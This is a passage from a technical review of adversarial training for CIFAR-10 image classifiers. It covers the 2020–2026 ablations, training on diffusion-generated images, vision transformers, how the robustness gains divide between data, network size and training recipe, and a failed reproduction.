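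RobustBench lists the resulting WideResNet-34-10 at 56.17%, about two points above Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES model of the same size. With extra photographs the method reached 60.04%, only half a point above Carmon and colleagues' model. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the method's gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. Extra data already reduces this overfitting, which likely explains the smaller gain.

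### Ablations on more than 150 networks

In the broadest test of the recipe, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Most were variations on one baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with ten-step PGD and early stopping on separate validation images. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 alone and others with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra photographs added. They scored the networks with a combination of attacks from AutoAttack and the MultiTargeted attack.

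Over ten training runs, the baseline averaged 50.80% without extra images and 58.41% with them, varying by about a quarter of a point. The result for each other setting comes from the better of two networks, chosen by their performance on the validation images. Gains of half a point are therefore not much larger than the variation between runs.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
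|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | 51.91% (+1.11) | 59.45% (+1.04) |
| Larger network: WideResNet-34-20 | 52.91% (+2.11) | 60.90% (+2.49) |
| Larger network: WideResNet-46-20 | 53.24% (+2.44) | 61.14% (+2.73) |
| SiLU activation function | 51.40% (+0.60) | 59.54% (+1.13) |
| Weight averaging, best rate | 52.31% (+1.51) | 59.14% (+0.73) |
| Extra images fill 70% of each batch, not 50% | – | 59.36% (+0.95) |
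| New selection of 500,000 extra images | – | 59.12% (+0.71) |
| 16 attack steps in training, not 10 | 51.31% (+0.51) | 58.87% (+0.46) |
| No weight decay | 45.74% (−5.06) | 53.58% (−4.83) |

The gain from the TRADES loss contradicts Rice and colleagues' conclusion that early-stopped PGD training does as well as TRADES, and it agrees with the margin in Pang and colleagues' tables. A newer loss called MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images, helped without extra data but not with it. Weak attacks also overstated MART's robustness. One large network trained with it scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD and 60.63% against the stronger attacks.

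**Model size.** Increasing either depth or width improved robustness, but depth improved it more for a similar training time. A WideResNet-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WideResNet-28-20, but was 0.96 points more robust without extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

The **activation function** is the simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a sharp corner in the function. SiLU is a smooth curve of similar shape. Earlier work on ImageNet had suggested that smoothness itself makes networks more robust, but Gowal and colleagues found no such pattern on CIFAR-10, where the smooth functions softplus and ELU did worse than ReLU.

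**Weight averaging.** The program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update moves it slightly toward the current weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ at 0.995, for example, the weights from each update make up half a percent of the new average. The averaged copy is used to classify test images. It was more robust than the ordinary weights and stayed at its peak for about 25 epochs, so exactly when training stopped mattered less. Without extra images, averaging helped at least as much as the TRADES loss and added almost no computation.

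**Extra images.** In Carmon and colleagues' recipe, extra photographs made up half of each batch, which gave each one a tenth of the weight of an original image. Raising their share to 70% increased that weight to about a quarter and improved accuracy. At 90% the benefit disappeared, and accuracy fell back to 58.06%.

An intermediate number of photographs also worked best. With new selections from the same collection, 200,000 images gave 57.29%, 500,000 gave 59.12%, and a million gave 58.89%. Selection starts with the images the classifier is most confident about, so a larger selection contains more pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. Gowal and colleagues used one of Uesato and colleagues' training schemes but selected the images as Carmon and colleagues had done, and 500,000 then worked better than 200,000. This suggests that the choice of images was the main reason 500,000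 had hurt Uesato and colleagues' network.

### The combined models

Gowal and colleagues' final models combined the TRADES loss, SiLU, weight averaging and, when extra images were used, the 70% share. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way with extra photographs scored 62.80%, 4.4 points above their baseline and 3.3 above Carmon and colleagues' model of the same size. The separate gains in the table, including the one from the new selection of images, sum to about 4.6 points, so the gains were nearly additive.

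They then moved to a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights instead of 36 million. Without extra images it reached 57.20% robust accuracy and 85.29% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy they cite was 53.74%, but Wu and colleagues' 56.17% appeared in the same month and came from a much smaller network. With extra photographs the large network reached 65.88% robust and 91.10% clean accuracy, while the earlier record for robust accuracy was 59.53%. Square Attack broke no image that the gradient-based attacks had missed, a good sign that the scores don't rest on gradient masking. RobustBench's lowest recorded results for the two models are 57.14% and 65.87%.

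## 2021 to 2023: training on millions of generated images

The extra photographs behind the 65.87% record of 2020 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. In spring 2021 two teams independently replaced them with generated images. They trained generative models only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, sampled a million or more images from the models, and added these to adversarial training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 63.58%. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) raised that of a WideResNet-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%.

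### The procedure

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set the method out in three steps:

1. Train two networks on the 50,000 images. One is an ordinary classifier, about 96% accurate on clean test images. The other is a generative model. The best results came from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps.
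2. Sample images from the generative model and label them with the ordinary classifier, until there are 100,000 for each class. These are pseudo-labels, as in Carmon and colleagues' work with photographs.
3. Train the robust classifier on both sets together, attacking real and generated images alike.

Write D for the real training set, D̂ for the generated one and g for the ordinary classifier. The objective is then

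$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in \hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(x))\Big]$$

The team used the TRADES loss for both terms. The constant α is the share of real images in each batch. When α is 0.3, a batch of 1,024 holds about 307 real images and 717 generated ones. An epoch is always 50,000 images, real and generated combined, so a larger stock of generated images doesn't lengthen training.

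Some later work skips the pseudo-labels by using a class-conditional generative model. The model takes a class as input, so an image it generates for "frog" already has that label.

### How images from the same 50,000 photographs can help

The generative model was trained only on images that the classifier could also have trained on, so it is not obvious what its samples add. Many researchers believed they added nothing, because classifiers trained on generated images usually did worse than those trained on the originals.

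Gowal and colleagues' answer is that new images help robust training if they are varied and don't merely duplicate the originals. In theory, they can even be quite unrealistic. Gowal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier of unlimited capacity would do as well with them as with the true distribution of images if three conditions held:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
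- The generative model never produces an adversarial example against that classifier.
- Every sort of realistic image has some chance of appearing among the samples, however small.

Real networks have limited capacity, and for them the proof requires the generated distribution to match the distribution of real images. Otherwise, the network would use capacity on images that never occur.

To test whether low-quality images could help, the team fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and sampled a million images from it, which looked like colored blurs. When these made up 20% of each batch, they still raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 0.93 points, about as much as the TRADES loss had added in the 2020 ablations. Robust accuracy fell when they made up more than half of each batch. The WideResNet-70-16 still reached 59.83% robust accuracy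 with DDPM images whose pseudo-labels came from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

The team tested whether the generative models were reproducing their training images. They took 10,000 images from each generator and found each image's nearest neighbor among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other generated images, measuring distance in the features of a standard image network. With an ideal generator, the nearest neighbors would be split evenly among the three sets.

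| Source of a million images | FID | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
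| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real images, so lower is better. The last column is for a WideResNet-28-10, which scored 54.44% without generated images. DDPM images were near test images, which the generator had never seen, as often as they were near training images, so the generator was not mainly copying. Images made by blending pairs of training images had a training image as their nearest neighbor 90% of the time. Gowal and colleagues warn that the distance measure used to find nearest neighbors is crude.

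### When robustness carries over to real images

Sehwag and colleagues approached the question through a bound. They define a classifier's robustness on a distribution as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. If R is this average, h the classifier, D now the distribution of real images and D̃ that of generated ones, then

$$|R(h, D) - R(h, \tilde D)| \le W(D, \tilde D)$$

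where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance: the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the images of each class to turn one distribution into the other. To see why, pair a real image with a generated image of the same class at distance d, and suppose that a change of size r makes the classifier fail on the generated one. Starting from the real image, an attacker can reach the same failure with a change of at most d + r. The two robustness values therefore differ by at most d, and averaging over the best pairing gives W.

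With millions of generated images, the classifier no longer memorizes its training set, but it loses some accuracy because generated images are distributed differently from real ones. Gowal and colleagues measured something close to this loss by training networks on generated images alone. With a million DDPM images, robust accuracy was 5.74 points lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on new DDPM images. With BigGAN, an older type of generator, the difference was 51.61 points.

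W is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimate closeness with a classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Without an attack, even a four-layer network was almost always right, so the task is too easy to be informative. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy falls toward 50%, the level of guessing, and it falls sooner when the two distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line.

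For each of seven generators, they then trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, more than the 48.7% from the 50,000 real training images. StyleGAN was the second-best generator at 45.0%, and the worst gave 32.4%. ARC ranked all seven in order of robust accuracy. FID ranked StyleGAN ahead of DDPM and the third-best generator last. Seven generators is a small sample, but the result agrees with the table above, where StyleGAN2 also had the better FID and the less robust network.

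### CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues also improved robust accuracy by altering the original photographs, an approach that had failed in 2020. They used CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with a piece of another. CutMix alone did not improve the best robust accuracy reached during training, consistent with what Rice and colleagues had found for similar methods. Combined with weight averaging, it added about 3 points.

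Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* by comparing the averaged weights to an ensemble of recent snapshots of the network. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With ordinary random cropping, robust overfitting makes the snapshots progressively worse, and these worse snapshots enter the average. With CutMix, the snapshots stay about equally accurate but differ in their predictions on individual images, and the averaged network keeps improving to the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out patches, still allowed overfitting and gained less from averaging. MixUp, which blends whole images, prevented overfitting but started from a lower level and ended only 0.91 points above random cropping.

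| Robust accuracy, with weight averaging | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| One million DDPM images | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| DDPM images and CutMix | 60.73% | 64.20% |

When the smaller network was trained with generated images, CutMix did not improve its robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 87.33%. With photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a percentage point but raised the larger network's to 66.56%. The smaller network probably lacked the capacity to use more varied data.

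### From one million images to 100 million

In October 2021, Gowal and colleagues raised the number of DDPM images to 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. The WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% clean accuracy and 66.11% under AutoAttack, or 66.10% with their own added attack. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher than the 2020 record with real photographs but below Rebuffi and colleagues' 66.56%. A ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights reached 58.50%, more than the 267-million-weight network had reached on CIFAR-10 alone a year earlier. The number of images and the length of training changed together, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

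### Better diffusion images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but switched the generator to a class-conditional elucidating diffusion model (EDM), a 2022 design. EDM images look no different from DDPM images, but their FID is 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the DDPM images in earlier work. A WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with one million EDM images scored 63.35%. Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to get the same architecture to 63.38%.

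With 50 million EDM images and 2,000 epochs, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy, both about 4.5 points higher than the 2021 model's. By the team's timings, this run takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors.

**Number of images.** Wang and colleagues varied the stock of generated images while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, with a WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs and batches of 512:

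| Generated images | Epoch of the best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
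| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 500,000 generated images, which are also enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Without generated images, robust accuracy ended nearly 60 points higher on the training set than on the test set. This gap closed as the number of generated images grew. Accuracy on attacked training images fell because the network could no longer memorize them, and accuracy on attacked test images rose.

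Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau at the end of the table to the network's limited capacity. The number of images used in training is probably also a factor. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use only 14 million, so the network is never trained on most of a set of 50 million.

Training for more epochs helped once there were enough images. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, the smaller network finished at 63.84% after 400 epochs, 65.63% after 800, 66.60% after 1,200, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's score, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

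**Image quality.** The team varied image quality without retraining the generator by changing the number of steps the diffusion model took to turn noise into an image. Twenty steps gave both the lowest FID and the highest robust accuracy. Forty steps raised FID slightly, to 1.88, and lowered robust accuracy to 63.03%. Five steps raised FID above 35 and lowered robust accuracy by more than five points. In a separate test with an older diffusion model, better sampling methods lowered FID from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then 61.46%.

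Class-conditional images beat unconditional ones by 0.9 points at 20 steps. Their FID was lower (1.82 against 1.96), but they also had different labels, so FID may not explain the whole difference. Researchers later included the link between FID and robust accuracy in a scaling law.

With one million generated images, training worked best when 30% of each batch was real. With five million, 20% did better than 30% in all three comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.2 points. Repeated runs varied by about 0.12 points, so the exact ratio hardly matters between 20% and 30%. As in the DDPM experiments, training on a million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

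### What did not help

More elaborate image augmentation stopped helping. With one million EDM images, random cropping and flipping gave 63.35%, compared with 63.30% for Cutout, 63.12% for RandAugment, 62.86% for AutoAugment and 62.81% for CutMix. IDBH, which was designed for adversarial training and had worked best without extra data, gave 63.24%. The gain Rebuffi and colleagues got from CutMix therefore seems limited to cases where images are scarce.

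Raising the TRADES penalty weight β from 5 to 8 also brought no benefit. It lowered clean accuracy by almost a point and left robust accuracy about the same. In 2020, Pang and colleagues had found that larger batches hurt when the learning rate stayed the same. With five million generated images, however, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points.

Training on images from a poor generator could fail to improve robustness. In Sehwag and colleagues' main experiment, StyleGAN images lowered the WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM images raised it to 60.6%.

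*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal, in addition to the images it generates. Training classifiers to align their representations with those of the diffusion model consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings in the study.

### A small gain from architecture

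Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for improvements in the network itself. They worked out their design rules on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and then applied them to the CIFAR networks:

- Make the network deeper and narrower. They divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged over all stages but the last. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, while a standard ResNet-50 has 32.
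- Shrink the image less abruptly in the first layers, using filters that overlap.
- Add squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel by a factor computed from the whole image. Earlier work had found that these hurt robustness on CIFAR-10, but it had tested only one setting, which compressed the channel information 16-fold. Peng and colleagues found that less compression gave better robustness.
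- Use a smooth activation function such as SiLU. On ImageNet this alone added 3.5 points under a ten-step PGD attack, far more than the 0.6 points in the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10.

In their paper, these changes raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 65.02% to 66.33%. RobustBench lists a version trained with 50 million generated images at 71.07%. Wang and colleagues' standard network, trained with the same number of generated images, is listed at 70.69%, a difference of 38 of the 10,000 test images.

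### Vision Transformers

Until then, convolutional networks had set every CIFAR-10 record since 2017. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small patches and combines information from all of them in every layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighboring pixels. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and easily overfit small datasets. The best transformer on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table scores 57.58%.

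Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), argued that the shortage of images was the problem, and trained standard ViTs on Wang and colleagues' 50 million EDM images with the TRADES loss:

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
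| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The top score is 1.26 points above the 73.71% of the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench, and the top-scoring model also has higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network. With equal training, though, the large ViT beat the WideResNet-70-16 by only 1.5 points. It gained the other 2.8 points by training five times as long, for 10,000 epochs, and Wu and colleagues did not train a large WideResNet for that long.

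Their tests with different proportions of generated images support a shortage of training images as the explanation. After 1,000 epochs on real images alone, the smaller ViT scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD and only 77.16% on clean images. With 90% generated images in each batch, these scores were 73.77% and 94.40%. The researchers also checked whether their optimizer, Lion, explained the advantage over convolutional networks. Lion was essential for the ViT, which reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the usual stochastic gradient descent, but it raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by just 0.11 points.

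For the final scores, Wu and colleagues converted the networks from JAX to PyTorch and ran AutoAttack on the last checkpoint of each run. They did not use early stopping or choose checkpoints by robust accuracy. RobustBench had not added the ViTs by April 2026.

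## How much of the CIFAR-10 gain came from data, model size and training recipe

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 29.67 percentage points between the 2017 model and the WideResNet-94-16 that leads the leaderboard. The two differ in network size, training images and most details of the training recipe. Nobody has published experiments that go from the first model to the second by changing one factor at a time. However, some RobustBench entries share an architecture or a training set, and comparing them gives a first estimate of how much each factor contributed.

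### Comparisons that hold something fixed

"Recipe" here means everything except the network and the images, such as the loss, weight decay, weight averaging and length of training. The scores come from the AutoAttack column and, for some of these entries, are up to 0.13 points higher than the best known score.

| Ingredient | Held fixed | AutoAttack accuracy | Gain in points | What else differs |
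|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, 2017 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04% → 58.04% | 14.00 | The later score is the best of 19 later entries |
| Size: PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated images from 2021 | 58.63% → 63.44% | 4.81 | Network design, computation per image |
| Size: WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | Same | 63.44% → 66.11% | 2.67 | Computation per image |
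| Images: none to 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% → 64.25% | 7.05 | The second model also used CutMix |
| Images: 1 million to 100 million | Same | 64.25% → 66.11% | 1.86 | Longer training, no CutMix |
| Images: 100 million to 50 million better ones | Same | 66.11% → 70.69% | 4.58 | The newer generator also supplies the labels |

Clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 85.32% with the better training recipe, while adding images raised it from 85.29% to 93.25%.

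Progress from the recipe alone has nearly stopped. The 58.04% result dates from 2022, and two 2024 entries with the same network and no added images reached 57.09% and 57.30%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* aligned the classifier's internal features with a diffusion model's and reached 57.71% on this network, but its clean accuracy was 89.18%, almost four points above the 2022 model's.

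The gains from added images include some of the effect of longer training. In Wang and colleagues' runs, longer training helped mainly when there were many generated images, so one could reasonably attribute its gain to either data or computation.

The separate gains also add up to more than the total improvement, so some of them must overlap. The 2017 network is closer in size to the WideResNet-28-10 than to the PreActResNet-18, so only the second size comparison applies to it. Using that comparison, the gains from recipe, size and images add up to 14.00 + 2.67 + 13.49 = 30.16 points, but the 70.69% model is only 26.65 points above the 2017 model.

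### How the order of crediting changes the shares

Wang and colleagues' runs with a WideResNet-28-10 show one such overlap. They reported each run's accuracy at its best checkpoint and at the end of training, which gives scores with and without early stopping:

| | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 45.29% | 54.37% |
| One million generated images | 63.50% | 63.35% |

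Using both early stopping and the images gains 18.06 points over using neither. Adding early stopping first, as happened historically, gains 9.08 points, and adding the images then gains another 8.98. If the images are added first, they gain 18.21 points, and early stopping then loses 0.15. Both counter robust overfitting, so whichever is added second has less of it left to fix. Averaging the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, assigns 13.6 points to the images and 4.5 to early stopping. This average is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't predict how much either would add to a particular recipe.

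The same ambiguity affects the whole rise. In roughly historical order, it divides like this:

- **Recipe: 10.40 points.** Gowal and colleagues reached 54.44% in 2021 with a WideResNet-28-10 and no generated images, compared with 44.04% for the slightly larger 2017 network.
- **Network size: 2.70 points.** A WideResNet-70-16 without generated images reached 57.14%.
- **Generated images: 13.55 points**, including the longer training that they made worthwhile.
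- **Last step: 3.02 points.** The current leader has both a larger network and more images than the 70.69% model, and the leaderboard can't separate their effects.

By this count, images account for 46% of the rise, the recipe for 35% and network size for 9%. If the images had been added first and credited with the nine points that early stopping gained in Wang and colleagues' runs, the images' share would be about 76% and the recipe's about 4%. These alternative figures are rough because they apply a result from a modern recipe to the 2017 one.

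The credit for network size depends much less on the order. Gowal and colleagues' 2021 results supply all but one of these scores:

| Network | Weights | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50.64% | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

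The 56.66% is a RobustBench entry from Rebuffi and colleagues. The networks in the last column trained for longer. Replacing the WideResNet-28-10 with the WideResNet-70-16 adds 2.70, 2.85 or 2.72 points, depending on the number of images. The gain from replacing the ResNet-18 with the WideResNet-28-10 grows with the number of images, from 3.80 to 4.88 points.

The gain from adding weights shrinks quickly as networks grow. With 100 million images, each doubling of the number of weights adds nearly 3 points between the two smaller networks and about 0.9 between the two larger ones. With better training, a smaller network can also outperform a larger one. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-82-8, trained with 300 million generated images, at 71.59%, which beats the 70.69% of the WideResNet-70-16. The WideResNet-82-8 has less than a third as many weights, based on the rough rule that the number of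 weights grows with depth times the square of width.

### A controlled study of 320 networks

Leaderboard entries come from different teams using different code. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, removed that difference by training 320 CIFAR-10 networks with one program, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied six settings:

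- the loss: plain adversarial training or TRADES
- the network: WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16
- the activation function: ReLU or GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU
- the number of attack steps in training: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10
- the schedule: 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging
- the images: CIFAR-10 alone, or with a million of Gowal and colleagues' generated images

The options give 2 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 320 combinations, the number of networks they trained. For each network, they chose a checkpoint using 40-step PGD on part of the test set, then measured its accuracy with AutoAttack.

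Next they tried to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings alone. They used gradient-boosted regression, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They fitted 50 trees to 70% of the networks, and the predictions for the other 30% were close to the measured scores. They then ranked the settings by how useful each was for the prediction, and they hypothesize from this ranking that generated images, the loss and the number of weights are the main causes of progress.

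The good predictions show that the settings combine in a regular way, at least within the grid. They are weaker evidence about settings outside it, because the data used to fit the regression already included every option in other combinations. The importance scores also depend on which options the team included. The grid has no images from the better diffusion models that later added 4.58 points, so it probably understates how much data can contribute. The study also always paired weight averaging with four times as many epochs, so it can't separate their effects.

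### Why loss and weight averaging matter less with generated images

Without generated images, the accuracy of Debenedetti and colleagues' networks varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging. With a million generated images, this variation shrank and network size mattered more. In Gowal and colleagues' scores, the gain from the largest network stays about the same as images are added. If the other gains shrink, size accounts for more of the remaining differences, which may explain Debenedetti and colleagues' result.

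The likely reason is again robust overfitting. The TRADES penalty limits it by keeping the network's outputs from changing too sharply, and weight averaging does the same for the weights. Both help less when the network can't memorize its training set.

Two newer changes to the recipe fit this explanation. One is the improved Kullback–Leibler loss (IKL), a revision of the term in TRADES that compares the clean and attacked outputs. The other is the feature alignment from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, which includes results for both. The table shows how many points each added to robust accuracy:

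| Change | No generated images | 1 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKL loss | +1.88 | – | +0.44 |
| Feature alignment | +2.44 | +0.74 | +0.55 |

The runs without generated images used a WideResNet-34-10 and the others a WideResNet-28-10, so the network changes along with the data. Some baselines come from earlier papers rather than new runs. With one million images, feature alignment adds 0.74 points, only slightly more than the 0.61 points from training the baseline twice as long.

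RobustBench shows a similar pattern. The three recipes it lists for a WideResNet-28-10 with one million generated images score 60.75%, 60.97% and 61.04%. The recipes published in 2021 and 2022 for a WideResNet-34-10 without added images range from 52.86% to 58.04%.

The evidence about the loss is mixed, however. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 ablations, adding photographs halved the benefit of weight averaging but hardly changed the benefit of TRADES. The number of attack steps might explain part of the disagreement. Gowal and colleagues trained with ten steps and warn that using fewer than seven often produces gradient masking, whereas three of the five step counts in Debenedetti and colleagues' grid are below seven. The choice of loss may matter more in networks trained with so few steps.

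### The failed reproduction

The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%. Gowal and colleagues had trained a WideResNet-70-16 on one million generated images and reported a score of 63.58%. One combination in Debenedetti and colleagues' grid was meant to match that network, but it scored 59.92%, 3.66 points lower. They had written their program from scratch, guided by the papers, the released code and another researcher's advice on details such as leaving the network's normalization statistics unchanged while computing an attack. Repeated checks of the code and settings didn't reveal the cause of the gap.

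They conclude that the published methods may depend on details that are easy to get wrong, though they say an exact reproduction might be possible. The original result is probably sound, because RobustBench lists a similar model, with CutMix added, at 64.20%, and Wang and colleagues' separate program almost matched Gowal and colleagues' baseline without generated images. The new program more likely lacked a detail that nobody has identified. This makes the ranking of ingredients less certain, because the missing detail might interact with the settings in the grid.

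Either way, the gap is larger than most gains that papers claim for a single technique, and larger than the gain from replacing the WideResNet-28-10 with a network seven times its size. When a paper compares its method with a result copied from another paper, the difference may therefore come from the code.

Results also vary by chance between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times without generated images and found a spread of 0.39 points. If this is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.55 points, and two runs of the same method would differ by more than a point about one time in fifteen. Runs with generated images vary less, by about 0.12 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but many of the gains claimed for such runs are also smaller. Gains under a point are convincing only if both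 methods are run in the same program with several random seeds.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Pan and Yao (2026) argue that differences in architecture, training length and generated data make it unclear whether the top entries on RobustBench have better algorithms. Their *FastAT Benchmark* holds these factors fixed for fast adversarial training, which usually replaces the many attack steps of PGD with one. They implemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times on CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18, 100 epochs and no added images.

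| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33% | 6,954 seconds |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 seconds |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 seconds |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 seconds |
| Basic one-step training | 37.28% | 1,996 seconds |

Under equal conditions, seven of the leading methods score between 49.44% and 50.49%, even though they use quite different ideas. The methods differ more in reliability. One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses to near zero partway through training. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so its average is a poor guide to a typical run.

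Weight averaging appears to add 6.16 points to PGD training here, four times its effect in the 2020 ablations, but some of that gain may come from label smoothing. Pan and Yao write that they applied both techniques to every method, but the plain PGD row must have been trained without averaging and may have been trained without smoothing too. The difference from the 2020 result is another sign that a technique's effect depends on the rest of the training recipe.

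Pan and Yao also exclude generated images because they suspect that very large sets of them make training and test data less distinct and inflate robustness scores. But the generators behind the CIFAR-10 records of 2021 and 2023 learned only from the training images. If their output resembles the test images, they have modeled the distribution well, and training on that output is a legitimate way to improve a classifier. Excluding generated images is still useful for comparing algorithms.

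*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) follows the same protocol. Its one-step method collapsed in about half of all runs without a safeguard. With one, four runs averaged 50.45% and none collapsed. That is 0.35 points above NuAT and practically equal to PGD training with weight averaging, which takes far more computation. So the newest method mainly saves computation and does not raise the best accuracy for this network and dataset.

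The largest recent comparison covers fine-tuning, where adversarial training starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, two losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six small datasets, or 1,440 combinations, with settings tuned separately for each. The datasets include aircraft, flowers and satellite images but not CIFAR-10, and training used a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the results bear only indirectly on the CIFAR-10 record. It tests every network on clean images, on attacks under three norms and on ordinary image damage such as blur and noise.

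TRADES did better than plain adversarial training overall, and its advantage grew with network size. This fits the idea that the choice of loss matters when training images are scarce. The best combination was a large convolutional network pretrained with labels on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, then fine-tuned with TRADES.

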